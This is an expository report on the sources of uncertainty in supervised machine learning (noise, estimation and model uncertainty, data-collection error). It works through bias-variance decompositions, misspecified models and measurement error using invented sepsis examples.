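# Sources of uncertainty in supervised machine learning: noise, model uncertainty and data-collection error

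## What a supervised model predicts and three ways it can be wrong

In supervised machine learning, a computer program derives a rule from many solved examples, and people use the rule to predict the answer in new cases. Each example pairs a description of a case with its answer, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, a loan application with a record of whether the borrower repaid, or a patient's measurements with a diagnosis.

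The predictions are often wrong, for three largely unrelated reasons. Some outcomes vary even among cases with identical recorded data. Some rules are bad because somebody chose an unsuitable kind of rule or had too few examples to determine it well. And some datasets misrepresent the world they came from. The distinction matters because a remedy for one fault, usually collecting more examples, can leave the others unchanged.

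### The set-up

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 30% chance of developing sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. (The sepsis figures here and below are invented.) The *features*, written X, are the model's inputs, such as temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and age. A small x stands for one particular set of readings. The *outcome*, written Y, is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. The *training data* are N pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), from past patients whose features and outcome the hospital recorded.

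A supervised model estimates the true conditional distribution of Y given x, written p(y|x). For a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis, this is the share who develop it among all patients in the population with exactly these readings. Nobody knows that share, and the model's 30% is an estimate of it.

The number therefore describes a group, even when it appears next to one person's name. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) says that truly individual risks do not exist. A patient belongs to countless groups, and the choice of features determines which group the risk is calculated from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose the hospital also measures lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. If half of the patients in the 30% group have high lactate and a 50% risk,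 and the other half have low lactate and a 10% risk, all three figures are correct for their respective groups.

To estimate p(y|x), the designers first choose a class of candidate models, which machine-learning researchers call the hypothesis space. It might contain every weighted sum of the features, squeezed through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1 (this is logistic regression), or every setting of the internal weights of a certain neural network. They also choose a loss function ℓ, a penalty for each prediction that misses. Fitting is then a search through the candidates h for the one with the lowest average penalty on the training data:

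$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The choice of penalty determines what the model's output means. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that an ideal model trained with squared error predicts the average outcome at x, while one trained with cross-entropy predicts the probability that y equals 1. The cross-entropy penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a 30% forecast of sepsis, the penalty is 1.20 if the patient becomes septic and 0.36 if not. Over many patients, the average penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true share who become septic.

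The designers want a low *expected* penalty over the whole population, not just a low penalty on past patients. They cannot compute the expected penalty because they do not know the population's distribution, so they set some cases aside as *test data* and measure the penalty there. The penalty is often higher on test data than on training data, and a large difference indicates overfitting, meaning the model has adapted to chance features of its training sample. In the running example of Duarte and colleagues, a neural network separates electrons from protons by the energy they deposit in a detector.

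All of this assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, or "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). Independence means that, once the population is known, one patient's record gives no information about the next patient's. Hospital data routinely violate this assumption, for example when the same person comes in three times or one doctor writes the diagnosis in hundreds of the files.

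The assumption of a single population causes a subtler problem. If the designers split their records at random into training and test data, both sets come from the same hospital and period, with the same instruments and the same way of recording diagnoses. A good test score then shows only that the model works on similar records, and it could still fail next winter or in another town. Duarte and colleagues argue that the real source of systematic uncertainty is this mismatch between the data used to measure a classifier's performance and the unlabelled data it later has to classify.

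They give a simple way for the mismatch to arise. Developers often train on equal numbers of both classes, although one class is rare in reality. Take a sepsis model that learned from equal numbers of septic and non-septic patients and now gives someone a 90% chance. Those readings are nine times as common among septic patients as among the others. On a ward where only 5% of patients have sepsis, odds of 5 to 95 multiplied by nine come to 45 to 95, or a chance of about 32%. The fitting went perfectly well, and the physician is still off by a factor of almost three. (The correction assumes that septic patients have the same range of readings in both places, and likewise for the others.)

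### Why the physician's 30% can mislead

The simplest reason for a surprising outcome is that similar patients differ. Two patients on the ward with the same readings get the same 30% prediction, but one develops sepsis and the other goes home. The prediction isn't wrong in either case. *JUCAL (2026)*, a paper on adjusting the stated uncertainty of classifiers, points out that even someone with perfect knowledge of p(y|x) would face this spread. More records of the same kind will not narrow it, but a new measurement such as lactate may.

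But the model may be wrong, and the true share for these readings could be 45%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identify the sources of such errors by comparing three predictors: the best possible one, the best one in the chosen class, and the one that fitting produced. If the best possible predictor lies outside the class, more data cannot make the model match it. For example, sepsis can cause either a fever or an abnormally low temperature, so a model whose predicted risk can only rise with temperature will misjudge patients with low temperatures however many records it is trained on. The gap between the fitted predictor and the best one in the class comes from limited data. If only a dozen training patients had readings close to these, another sample of the same size might have led to a prediction of 20% or 50%. More records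 help reduce this gap.

Finally, the records themselves may be at fault. A hospital's files show sepsis only where someone entered the diagnosis, and staff may have missed one case in five. The files may also omit patients whom the hospital transferred elsewhere, or they may come from an intensive-care unit while the physician works on a general ward. A model trained on such records from a hundred thousand patients can fit them very well, and its 30% will then be an excellent estimate of how often that hospital *enters a diagnosis of sepsis* for patients with these readings. The test data contain the same omissions, so the test score does not reveal the problem.

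### Where the words come from

The usual technical names for these kinds of uncertainty, "aleatory" and "epistemic", are much older than machine learning. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the modern concept of probability has had two sides since it began around 1660. The aleatory side, named from the Latin for dice, concerns chance devices and the stable frequencies they produce. The epistemic side concerns how strongly the evidence justifies a belief.

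Risk analysts put the pair to practical use. Stephen Hora applied it to hazardous waste in 1996. Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, writing about the safety of structures in 2009, asked in their title whether the distinction matters, and answered that the label on a given uncertainty depends on choices the analyst makes in building a model. (The lactate example has already shown this: one extra blood test turns part of the "chance" into something knowable.)

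Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the contrast with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili might put the odds at fifty-fifty both that a coin will land heads and that "kichwa" means head rather than tail. Before the flip, they can look up the meaning of the word but not how the coin will land.

In machine learning, Robin Senge and colleagues took up the distinction in 2014 with a way to quantify both kinds of uncertainty for medical decisions. In 2017, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal argued for it in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. By then the need for it was fairly obvious. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that assigned 83% certainty to one wrong answer ("typewriter keyboard") and 88% to another ("stone wall"). Their 2021 survey in the journal *Machine Learning* became a standard reference for the vocabulary.

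They also report the objection that the origin of the uncertainty may make no difference to somebody who has to decide now, since a 50% chance is the same whether it comes from a coin toss or from ignorance of Swahili. This seems right for immediate decisions. But a physician can often wait or order another test, and a developer can collect more cases, and whether there is anything left to find out matters a great deal for those decisions.

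Faulty records have no obvious place in this scheme. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention imprecise data in their introduction, and when they list the sources of uncertainty, they treat data quality as part of the gap between the fitted predictor and the best one in its class. This is an awkward fit because more data usually narrows that gap but doesn't correct a systematic recording error. If a hospital's records miss one sepsis case in five, adding more records collected the same way won't lower that rate.

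Statisticians from survey research start earlier, with how the dataset was made. They ask who could have been included, who dropped out, what the instrument actually measured and who assigned the labels, and they have long catalogued these sources of error under the name total survey error. Applied to machine learning, their approach makes data-collection error a separate category alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It also gives reason to doubt that noise is "irreducible", as it is often called. Better measurements and additional features, which people choose when they design a study, can reduce noise, although more cases will not.

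*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) broadens the idea by adding "ontological" uncertainty to the usual pair. This is doubt about whether the chosen variables, categories and kind of model suit the problem at all. Fauriat argues that error bars don't reflect anything the analyst left out. One example is a clinical model that passes validation and then performs worse in a population with a different mix of disease severity. The essay is a synthesis without new data, and Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the prose, but the example is sound. Fauriat also concludes that no formal method can capture this kind of doubt, which goes further than the survey statisticians would. Once someone has identified a particular fault, such as the missed fifth of the diagnoses, they can use ordinary probability theory to work out its effect on a prediction, but they can't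 do this for faults nobody has thought of.

### Four meanings of "data uncertainty"

A reader who looks up "data uncertainty" will find at least four different things under that name.

The phrase most often means noise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI (2026)* uses it as a synonym for aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (2026)* does too, and gives the example of a fair coin, where no further training data would improve on a forecast of 50%.

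Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, mean something that further training data *would* improve. Their data uncertainty is the variation in a fitted model that comes from having drawn this dataset of N cases and not another. They keep it apart from "procedural" uncertainty, which comes from accidents of training such as the random starting weights of a network. (Confusingly, their abstract also describes aleatoric uncertainty as "data-related".)

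Barreñada and colleagues use the phrase for differences in how people define and measure the features and the outcome, including measurement error and patterns of missing values. Survey statisticians use it even more broadly, for any doubt about how a dataset relates to the world, including doubt about undocumented parts of its creation.

These are different ideas. Barreñada and colleagues warn that a huge dataset may *increase* data uncertainty, because data quality tends to fall. That is sensible advice in their sense of the term, but it is close to a contradiction if the term means variation between samples, as it does for Jiménez and colleagues, because that variation normally shrinks as samples grow.

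The word "statistical" can cause similar confusion. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give it as another name for aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* advises against linking the two words, because physicists call an uncertainty statistical when it shrinks with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty does not.

### The terms used from here on

Because of this confusion, the rest of this report does not use the term "data uncertainty". *Noise* means aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, written Var(Y|x). *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Under the statisticians' definition, it includes all uncertainty that is not noise. The table lists the narrower terms, along with other writers' names for the same or similar things.

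| Term | Meaning | Related names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation uncertainty | How much a fitted model would change with another sample of the same size from the same population | "Approximation uncertainty" in Hüllermeier and Waegeman |
| Model uncertainty | Doubt about whether the chosen kind of model can represent the true relation; the resulting systematic error is *model bias* | "Approximation error", for part of it, in Jiménez and colleagues |
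| Data-collection error | Any gap between the recorded data and the world they stand for: missing cases, wrong measurements, wrong labels, wrong population | "Applicability uncertainty", which overlaps with it, in Barreñada and colleagues |
| Label error | A difference between the recorded outcome and the true one | "Label noise" |
| Selection | The process that decides which cases enter the data | "Representation" in survey research |
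| Distribution shift | A difference between the population that supplied the training data and the one in which people use the model | "Domain shift" in Duarte and colleagues; "population uncertainty" in Barreñada and colleagues |

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which the model forecasts a 70% chance of rain. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the model's predicted interval or set contains the outcome. A *second-order method* produces many plausible predictive distributions for the same case, for instance by training a network several times from different starting weights, and estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much they differ.

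## Probability theory: noise, estimation and the wrong model

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines noise as Var(Y|x) and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. If 30% of patients with the same readings develop sepsis, the noise in that yes-or-no outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It would be zero if the readings determined the outcome, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the patients develop sepsis.

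The variance here is that of the true distribution, so it depends on the population and the list of features, and no choice of model can change it. This half of the definition is stronger than the other, "remaining uncertainty", which Gruber and colleagues themselves call vague and of limited value. To make it more precise, they use the bias-variance decomposition, an old result in statistics.

### Splitting the expected error

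Suppose a fitted model predicts ŷ for a new case with features x. Write μ(x) for the true average outcome at x. Another training sample would have led to another ŷ, so write m(x) for the average of ŷ over all training samples of the same size. The error then has three pieces:

$$Y - \hat{y} = (Y - \mu(x)) + (\mu(x) - m(x)) + (m(x) - \hat{y})$$

Now square both sides and average over two things: the outcomes of new cases with features x, and the training samples D that chance could have delivered. Squaring gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products all average to zero, because Y − μ(x) averages to zero over new cases, m(x) − ŷ averages to zero over training samples, μ(x) − m(x) is a fixed number, and the new outcome is independent of the training sample. The squares remain:

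$$E_{Y,D}[(Y-\hat{y})^2 \mid x] = \underbrace{Var(Y|x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{Var_D(\hat{y})}_{\text{variance of the fit}} + \underbrace{(m(x)-\mu(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

The noise is an average over new cases only, and the variance of the fit is an average over training samples only. The bias compares the average prediction with the average outcome. (If training also involves chance, such as random starting weights, the average over D has to include that too.)

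In the sepsis example, suppose the true share for these readings is 45%, and models trained on different samples predict 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The noise is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, the variance of the fit is 0.01 and the squared bias is 0.0225, for a total of 0.28. Almost nine-tenths of the expected squared error is noise, although the average prediction is 15 points too low. A developer who looks only at the total could easily miss this bias, which matters a lot to the physician.

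Gruber and colleagues match the variance of the fit to estimation uncertainty and the bias to model uncertainty. This is roughly right, but Brown and Ali (2024) show in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that bias depends on more than the choice of model class. They split bias into approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error is how much higher the expected penalty is for the best candidate in the class than for the best possible predictor. Estimation bias is the further difference between that best candidate and the average fitted model.

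Estimation bias can be negative, as Brown and Ali illustrate with decision stumps, which predict one value below a threshold and another above it. The average of two stumps, with thresholds at 1.6 and 2.1, has three steps, so it isn't a stump, and it may fit the data better than any stump could. In their simulation with decision trees, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, although the best tree in the class still had an approximation error. So zero bias doesn't prove that the class contains the truth. With real data, nobody can calculate the bias directly, because μ(x) is unknown.

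### Does total uncertainty add up?

The decomposition is a sum, but Gruber and colleagues state that even in simple linear regression, one cannot write total uncertainty as noise plus estimation uncertainty.

Suppose the true relation is a straight line plus normally distributed noise with variance σ² = 4, and the developers fit a line by least squares, meaning that they minimise the sum of squared errors. The uncertainty of the fitted line at a new point x₀ depends on the *leverage* h, which measures how far x₀ lies from the training cases and how many of them there are:

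$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

With five training cases and a new case at their average, h is 1/5. The fitted line then has a variance of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 at that point. This adds to the noise variance of 4, so the prediction error has a variance of 4 + 0.8 = 4.8.

Unlike variances, the widths of prediction intervals don't add, because width is proportional to the standard deviation. The total standard deviation here is √4.8 = 2.19, whereas the separate standard deviations, 2 for the noise and 0.89 for the fit, sum to 2.89. Gruber and colleagues make their claim about the formula for a prediction interval, where it is correct. It would be false for variances with a known noise level, and would contradict the decomposition they derive a page later. They conclude, more carefully, that the additive formula is "not universally valid".

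There is a further complication, which I think supports them more than the square root does, though only in small samples.

In practice, developers have to estimate the noise level from the same few cases. With five cases and two fitted coefficients, the estimate of σ² has a standard deviation of about 3.3 around the true value of 4. This error comes from lack of knowledge, but it enters the term that is supposed to represent noise. The usual remedy is a wider interval. If the estimate equals the true value, a 95% interval from the five cases extends 7.0 either side of the prediction, compared with 4.3 when the noise level is known. With fifty cases and a new case three standard deviations from their average, the leverage is also 0.20, but the interval extends only 4.4 either side.

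Whether the errors add also depends on the penalty. Heskes (2025) proves in *Bias-variance decompositions* that, among continuous penalties that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only the g-Bregman divergences give a clean sum of noise, bias and variance. This family includes squared error and, after a small adjustment, cross-entropy, but not absolute error or the zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers.

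The sepsis ward example shows that the sum can fail badly when error is measured by counting wrong answers. Suppose again that the true share is 45%, so "no sepsis" is the better guess, and that 70% of training samples lead to a model that answers "sepsis". The expected error rate is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 52%. Under Heskes's general definitions, the noise is 0.45, the bias is 1 (because the typical answer differs from the best one) and the variance is 0.30. These add up to 1.75, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Variation between samples lowers the error rate here, since it would be 55% if every sample led to "sepsis".

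Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead criticize how machine-learning researchers often measure uncertainty with entropy, which is zero for a certain outcome and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. These researchers take the entropy of the overall prediction as the total, call the average entropy of the candidate models' predictions "aleatoric", and call the difference "epistemic". The two parts always add up to the total because the second is defined by subtraction, but the "aleatoric" figure is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be far off. For example, someone who considers only two models of a fair coin, always heads and always tails, would calculate zero noise.

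Bickford Smith and colleagues would start from the decision instead. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects, given their beliefs, from the best available action. This loss is the variance for squared error and the entropy for the logarithmic penalty. Two people with the same beliefs may therefore need different measures of uncertainty if they face different decisions.

### A straight line through a curve

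So far the straight line was the right model. Now suppose Y is actually x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the developers still fit a straight line.

The best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. The covariance is zero because the curve falls on the left exactly as it rises on the right, so the best line is flat, at the average of x², which is 1/3. At x = 1 the true average is 1, so the line is 2/3 too low, and a billion more cases would not change that. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* classifies this error as a systematic kind of epistemic uncertainty, because it persists until somebody corrects the modelling assumptions.

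The wrong model also distorts the stated uncertainty. The average squared bias of the flat line is 4/45, or about 0.089. If the true noise variance is 0.01, a developer who estimates noise from the scatter around the line will get about 0.099, nearly ten times the true value. Even so, the resulting 95% interval, from about −0.28 to 0.95, is too narrow where the bias is greatest. With normally distributed noise, it contains only about 31% of the outcomes at x = 1. Training many such lines on large samples wouldn't reveal the problem, since the lines would all be nearly the same. *JUCAL* points out that a typical ensemble of models from too restricted a class counts the approximation error as noise.

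What does fitting achieve, then, when every candidate is wrong? The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the candidate that gave the highest probability to the recorded outcomes. (This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy penalty.) As the sample grows, the average log-probability under each candidate p approaches its expected value under the truth f. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a candidate is from the truth:

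$$KL(f,p) = E_f[\log f(Y|x)] - E_f[\log p(Y|x)]$$

The term with log f is the same for all candidates, so maximising the expected log-probability is equivalent to minimising the divergence, averaged over the cases in the population. Gruber and colleagues sketch the proof that, under regularity conditions and with fewer parameters than cases, the fitted parameters converge to those of the closest candidate, whether or not the class contains the truth. For example, suppose the true risk of sepsis is 45% and the only candidates are 30%, with a divergence of 0.050, and 50%, with a divergence of 0.005. With enough patients, the maximum likelihood estimate will be 50%.

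Gruber and colleagues conclude that the likelihood approach is advisable even for misspecified models. That's reasonable advice about fitting, but "closest" is measured by an average over one particular population. If the training cases had come only from x between 0 and 1, the best line would have been x − 1/6, which is only 1/6 too low at x = 1. The likelihood also doesn't show how far the closest candidate is from the truth. The Akaike information criterion, a common score for comparing models, can rank the candidates, but it estimates the divergence only up to a constant that depends on the unknown truth, so the top-ranked one may still be poor.

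Brown and Ali treat bias and approximation error as equal for ordinary least squares. This is exact when the true relation is linear, but only approximate when it is not and the features are drawn at random. For example, in a small sample of two noise-free training cases, at a and b, the fitted line is (a + b)x − ab. Averaged over random draws of a and b, this line is zero everywhere, while the best line is constant at 1/3. At x = 1, the average prediction is therefore too low by 1, compared with 2/3 for the best line. This is consistent with a general result in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) that moving from fixed to randomly drawn features increases both bias and variance in least squares.

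### Which data would reduce the uncertainty?

Many writers define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind, which makes the flat line's bias hard to classify, because more cases won't reduce it but a better class of model will. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) describes two schools of thought. One counts the bias of a too-simple model as aleatoric, because it is irreducible within the chosen class, and the other counts it as epistemic, because the developers could choose another class. If aleatoric uncertainty is defined as Var(Y|x), the second school is right, because that quantity doesn't depend on the model.

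Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further with a case in which nobody has chosen a bad model. All training cases have X = 0, and their outcomes are fair coin flips. At X = 1, a hidden switch, set once by another fair coin flip, completely determines the outcome. Someone predicting the outcome at X = 1 would learn nothing about the switch from a million more cases at X = 0, but could learn its setting from a single case at X = 1.

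Anyone who knew the switch would have no doubt at X = 1, so the uncertainty there isn't noise. But it also doesn't fit the definition of epistemic uncertainty that Young quotes from Kendall and Gal, as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". Young proves that no classification can satisfy both that definition and the field's usual entropy-based measure, and proposes three categories: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

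Real datasets may rarely be so lopsided, and more data does eventually help if even a small share of cases comes from X = 1. But the sample can need to be very large. If one record in 10,000 has X = 1, a sample of 1,000 records has a 90% chance of containing none.

Some uncertainty about a model's weights does no harm to its predictions. Neural networks often have many more weights than they need, and different weights can produce identical outputs. If a network multiplies an input by one weight and then by another, the data can determine only the product. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that uncertainty about the weights can therefore persist however much data there is. The prediction may still be fully determined, so a physician needn't worry about this kind of uncertainty.

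### Noise depends on the recorded features

The lactate example showed that a new feature can reduce the noise. Gruber and colleagues use a die to illustrate the extreme case. Without any features, the variance of a fair roll is 35/12, or about 2.9, and all of it is noise. If somebody could measure the same die's starting position and every rotation, the result would be predictable and the noise would be zero.

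The law of total variance turns this into a formula. Let Z be a feature that nobody recorded:

$$Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x,Z) \mid x] + Var(E[Y|x,Z] \mid x)$$

Without Z, the noise equals the average noise that would remain if Z were known, plus the variance of the average outcomes across the groups Z defines. In an example from the appendix of Gruber and colleagues, Z splits the cases into two equal groups, with variances of 0.1 and 0.2 and average outcomes that differ by 1. The average variance within the groups is 0.15. Each group's average lies 0.5 from the overall average, which adds 0.5² = 0.25. The noise without Z is therefore 0.40, more than in either group.

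The extra 0.25 is noise by definition for someone who has only x, but a gap in knowledge for someone who could record Z. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's point about labels has since reached applied work. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026), a study of networks that map one function to another, makes the classification depend on what the network receives as input.

Leaving out a feature can also make the stated noise too small for some people. If the two groups had the same average outcome but still had variances of 0.1 and 0.2, the stated noise without Z would be 0.15 for everybody, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. If outcomes were also normally distributed within each group, a nominal 95% interval would cover about 98% of the first group and 91% of the second. Overall coverage would be close to 95%, so a routine check wouldn't reveal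 the problem. Gruber and colleagues add that standard training wouldn't select such a feature even if it were available, because it doesn't improve the predicted average. Their example is the identity of annotators who differ in reliability.

With yes-or-no outcomes, the two effects occur together because a single probability determines both the average and the variance. In the earlier example, patients have a 30% risk of sepsis overall. Half have high lactate and a 50% risk, and the other half have a 10% risk. The noise is 0.21 when lactate is unknown. When it is known, the noise is 0.25 for the first half and 0.09 for the second. The blood test makes outcomes more predictable on average, but the outcome of a patient with high lactate is less predictable than the physician thought. The test is still worth having because 50% is a more accurate estimate of that patient's risk than 30%.

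Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features tends to lower noise but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. In linear regression, for example, the average leverage of the training cases equals the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases. With 100 cases, going from 10 to 50 coefficients raises it from 0.10 to 0.50. If the noise variance stays at 4 because the added features are useless, the average variance of the prediction error rises from 4.4 to 6 for new cases with the same feature values as the training cases.

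### Do flexible models remove model uncertainty?

A neural network could fit the curve that the straight line could not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think model uncertainty mostly doesn't matter for people who use such networks. For methods with a very large hypothesis space, such as deep networks or nearest-neighbour classification, they consider it safe to assume that the best candidate in that space is close to the best possible predictor, so model uncertainty "essentially disappears". *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point and calls this uncertainty inconsequential for highly expressive classes.

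The mathematical basis is the universal approximation theorem. In the version that *JUCAL* cites, sufficiently large networks with a suitable activation function (the non-linear step inside each unit) can approximate any measurable function on a closed and bounded region. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that one also has to make other assumptions, including that the population doesn't suddenly change.

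Gruber and colleagues reject this view, arguing that it assumes the data include all relevant features, measured without error, and that many applications don't meet this requirement.

Gruber and colleagues' argument doesn't quite work for missing features, because the two sides have different targets in mind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether a model can represent the true distribution of Y given the *recorded* features. A flexible network trained without lactate can get arbitrarily close to 30% for the mixed group, which is correct for that group. By Gruber and colleagues' own definition, the missing lactate therefore counts as noise, not model uncertainty. They are right only if the target is the prediction one could make with lactate, which is a sensible target for a hospital deciding which tests to run. They have a stronger case on errors in the recorded features and labels, because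 a more flexible model still learns from the faulty records and can't correct them to match the patients.

The universal approximation theorem doesn't make it safe to ignore error from the choice of model. It guarantees that a good enough network exists, but not that a network of a given size is large enough or that training on a limited sample will find the right weights. Jiménez and colleagues accept that approximation error vanishes for universal approximators, but stress that bias from finite data and from regularization (deliberate limits on a model's complexity) remains. The theorem also covers only a bounded region. A network trained on x between −1 and 1 may reproduce the parabola there but predict almost anything at x = 2, where the true average is 4.

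Making a model class more flexible also tends to reduce one kind of epistemic uncertainty while increasing another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a classifier that draws a rectangle and labels points inside it positive and points outside it negative. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the training data agree on two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, they agree on none. The restricted class looks more certain only because it excludes tilted rectangles from the start, and that certainty is unfounded if the true shape is tilted.

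The usual textbook account of this exchange, in which larger models have less bias and more variance, doesn't always hold. Gruber and colleagues mention "double descent", in which error rises with model size but can fall again once the model has more parameters than training cases. They leave its connection to uncertainty as an open problem. So a developer can't infer the balance of bias and variance from the size of a network.

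### The view that all uncertainty is epistemic

All of this assumes that a true distribution of Y given x exists. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected that assumption. He wrote that "Probability does not exist" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. For a subjectivist like him, a probability is a person's rational degree of belief, and all uncertainty is in that sense epistemic.

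Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, defends this position with the example of a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. The program might calculate the 10,000th binary digit of pi, or it might use a source of real randomness. Someone who doesn't know which method it uses is uncertain about the output in either case, and can express that uncertainty as a 50% probability for each output. Fowlie cites the British statistician David Spiegelhalter to support the claim that epistemic probability can describe randomness too.

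The objection has some force in medicine. With enough measurements, no two patients have the same x, so the "share who develop sepsis among all patients with these readings" refers to people who mostly don't exist. Var(Y|x) is then a property of an imagined population, and somebody has to decide who belongs in it.

A subjectivist can still distinguish noise from ignorance. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has an unknown chance of heads, with all values from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Both have a 50% probability of landing heads on the next flip. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the unknown one, because a first head makes a second more likely only when the chance of heads is unknown. The variance of a single flip is 1/4 for both coins. For the fair coin, all of it is noise. For the unknown coin, 1/6 is expected noise and 1/12 comes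 from not knowing the chance of heads, which is the only part that further flips would remove.

De Finetti's representation theorem makes this general. If a person regards a potentially endless series of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their joint probability, then that person's beliefs have the same form as if the outcomes were independent given an unknown long-run frequency. "Noise" is then the uncertainty that would remain after learning the frequency. A subjectivist can read every formula above as a statement about beliefs.

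The theorem doesn't specify which cases to treat as exchangeable. A physician who groups this winter's patients with last year's is making a judgement, as is a statistician who assumes a single population. Beliefs can also be consistent but inaccurate. Bickford Smith and colleagues, whose framework starts from subjective beliefs, stress that an action can be optimal under someone's beliefs and still turn out badly. A subjectivist who gives many patients a 30% risk of sepsis still has to count how many develop it to check whether that estimate is accurate.

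## Probability theory: what errors in the data do to a prediction

The calculations so far took the training records at face value. Total survey error, the survey statisticians' catalogue of what can go wrong with records, follows two chains in the version that Robert Groves and colleagues set out in the textbook *Survey Methodology*. The measurement chain runs from the thing researchers want to know about to the value in the file. The representation chain runs from the population they want to know about to the cases in the file. *TED-On* (2019), an adaptation of the scheme to data from online platforms, lists errors that can enter along the way. (The hospital examples in the table are invented.)

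| Chain | Error | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Validity: the file holds a different quantity from the one of interest | A billing code stands in for the disease |
| Measurement | Response or measurement error: the value differs from the true one | A thermometer reads half a degree low |
| Measurement | Processing error: later handling changes the value | A clerk types 38.9 for 39.8 |
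| Representation | Coverage error: the source of cases leaves out part of the population | Some clinics keep no electronic files |
| Representation | Sampling error: chance decides which cases enter | Another thousand patients would give slightly different shares |
| Representation | Nonresponse: selected cases are missing, wholly or in part | The files of transferred patients stop at the transfer |
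| Representation | Adjustment error: weights meant to correct the sample miss the mark | Weights for age and sex ignore how ill the patients are |

In *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) describe undercoverage as a zero chance of being included in the sample, as for households without internet in a web survey. Weighting can't represent these households because none are in the sample to receive extra weight.

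Gruber and colleagues use "error" to mean both random scatter and constant distortion. Where no true value exists, they count as error any departure from what the data collectors meant to capture.

In 2023, Brady West and colleagues extended the scheme beyond surveys in an open online course, under the name Total Data Quality. The same two chains apply, for example, to animal photographs collected from the web. Annotators mistake a wolf for a dog, software shrinks the pictures until the ears blur, and people photograph cats far more often than moles. Government statisticians also start from total survey error in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024), a proposal for using machine learning in their work.

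Sampling error is the only row of the table that corresponds to estimation uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of cases grows. Random measurement errors also shrink in a survey's *average* of a numerical quantity, because readings that are too high cancel readings that are too low, but they don't cancel this way in a prediction.

### Errors in the features

Suppose an outcome Y depends on a quantity Z, such as a patient's true body temperature, while the file contains only an imprecise reading X. In units that keep the arithmetic simple, let

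$$Y = Z + e, \qquad X = Z + u$$

where Z, u and e are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. Z has a variance of 1, the reading error u also has a variance of 1, and e has a variance of 0.5. A model that received the true temperature would face a noise of 0.5.

A model that receives X has to work out what the reading implies about Z. A high reading usually comes from a fairly high temperature combined with an upward error. Because Z and u vary equally here, the best guess at Z is half the reading, and the variance that remains around this guess is (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Once Z is known, the reading adds nothing about Y, so the law of total variance gives

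$$Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|Z) \mid x] + Var(E[Y|Z] \mid x) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$$

The thermometer has doubled the noise and halved the slope, since the best prediction is X/2 from the reading but Z from the true temperature. The halved slope would badly mislead somebody who wants to know how strongly temperature affects the outcome, but it is the right slope for predicting outcomes from this thermometer's readings.

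As the reading errors grow, the noise approaches 1.5, the variance of Y with no features. Gruber and colleagues treat a missing feature as this limiting case, and add that related features pick up the effect of a badly measured one. Heart rate rises with fever, so in a model with good pulse readings and poor temperature readings, pulse will pick up part of the fever's effect.

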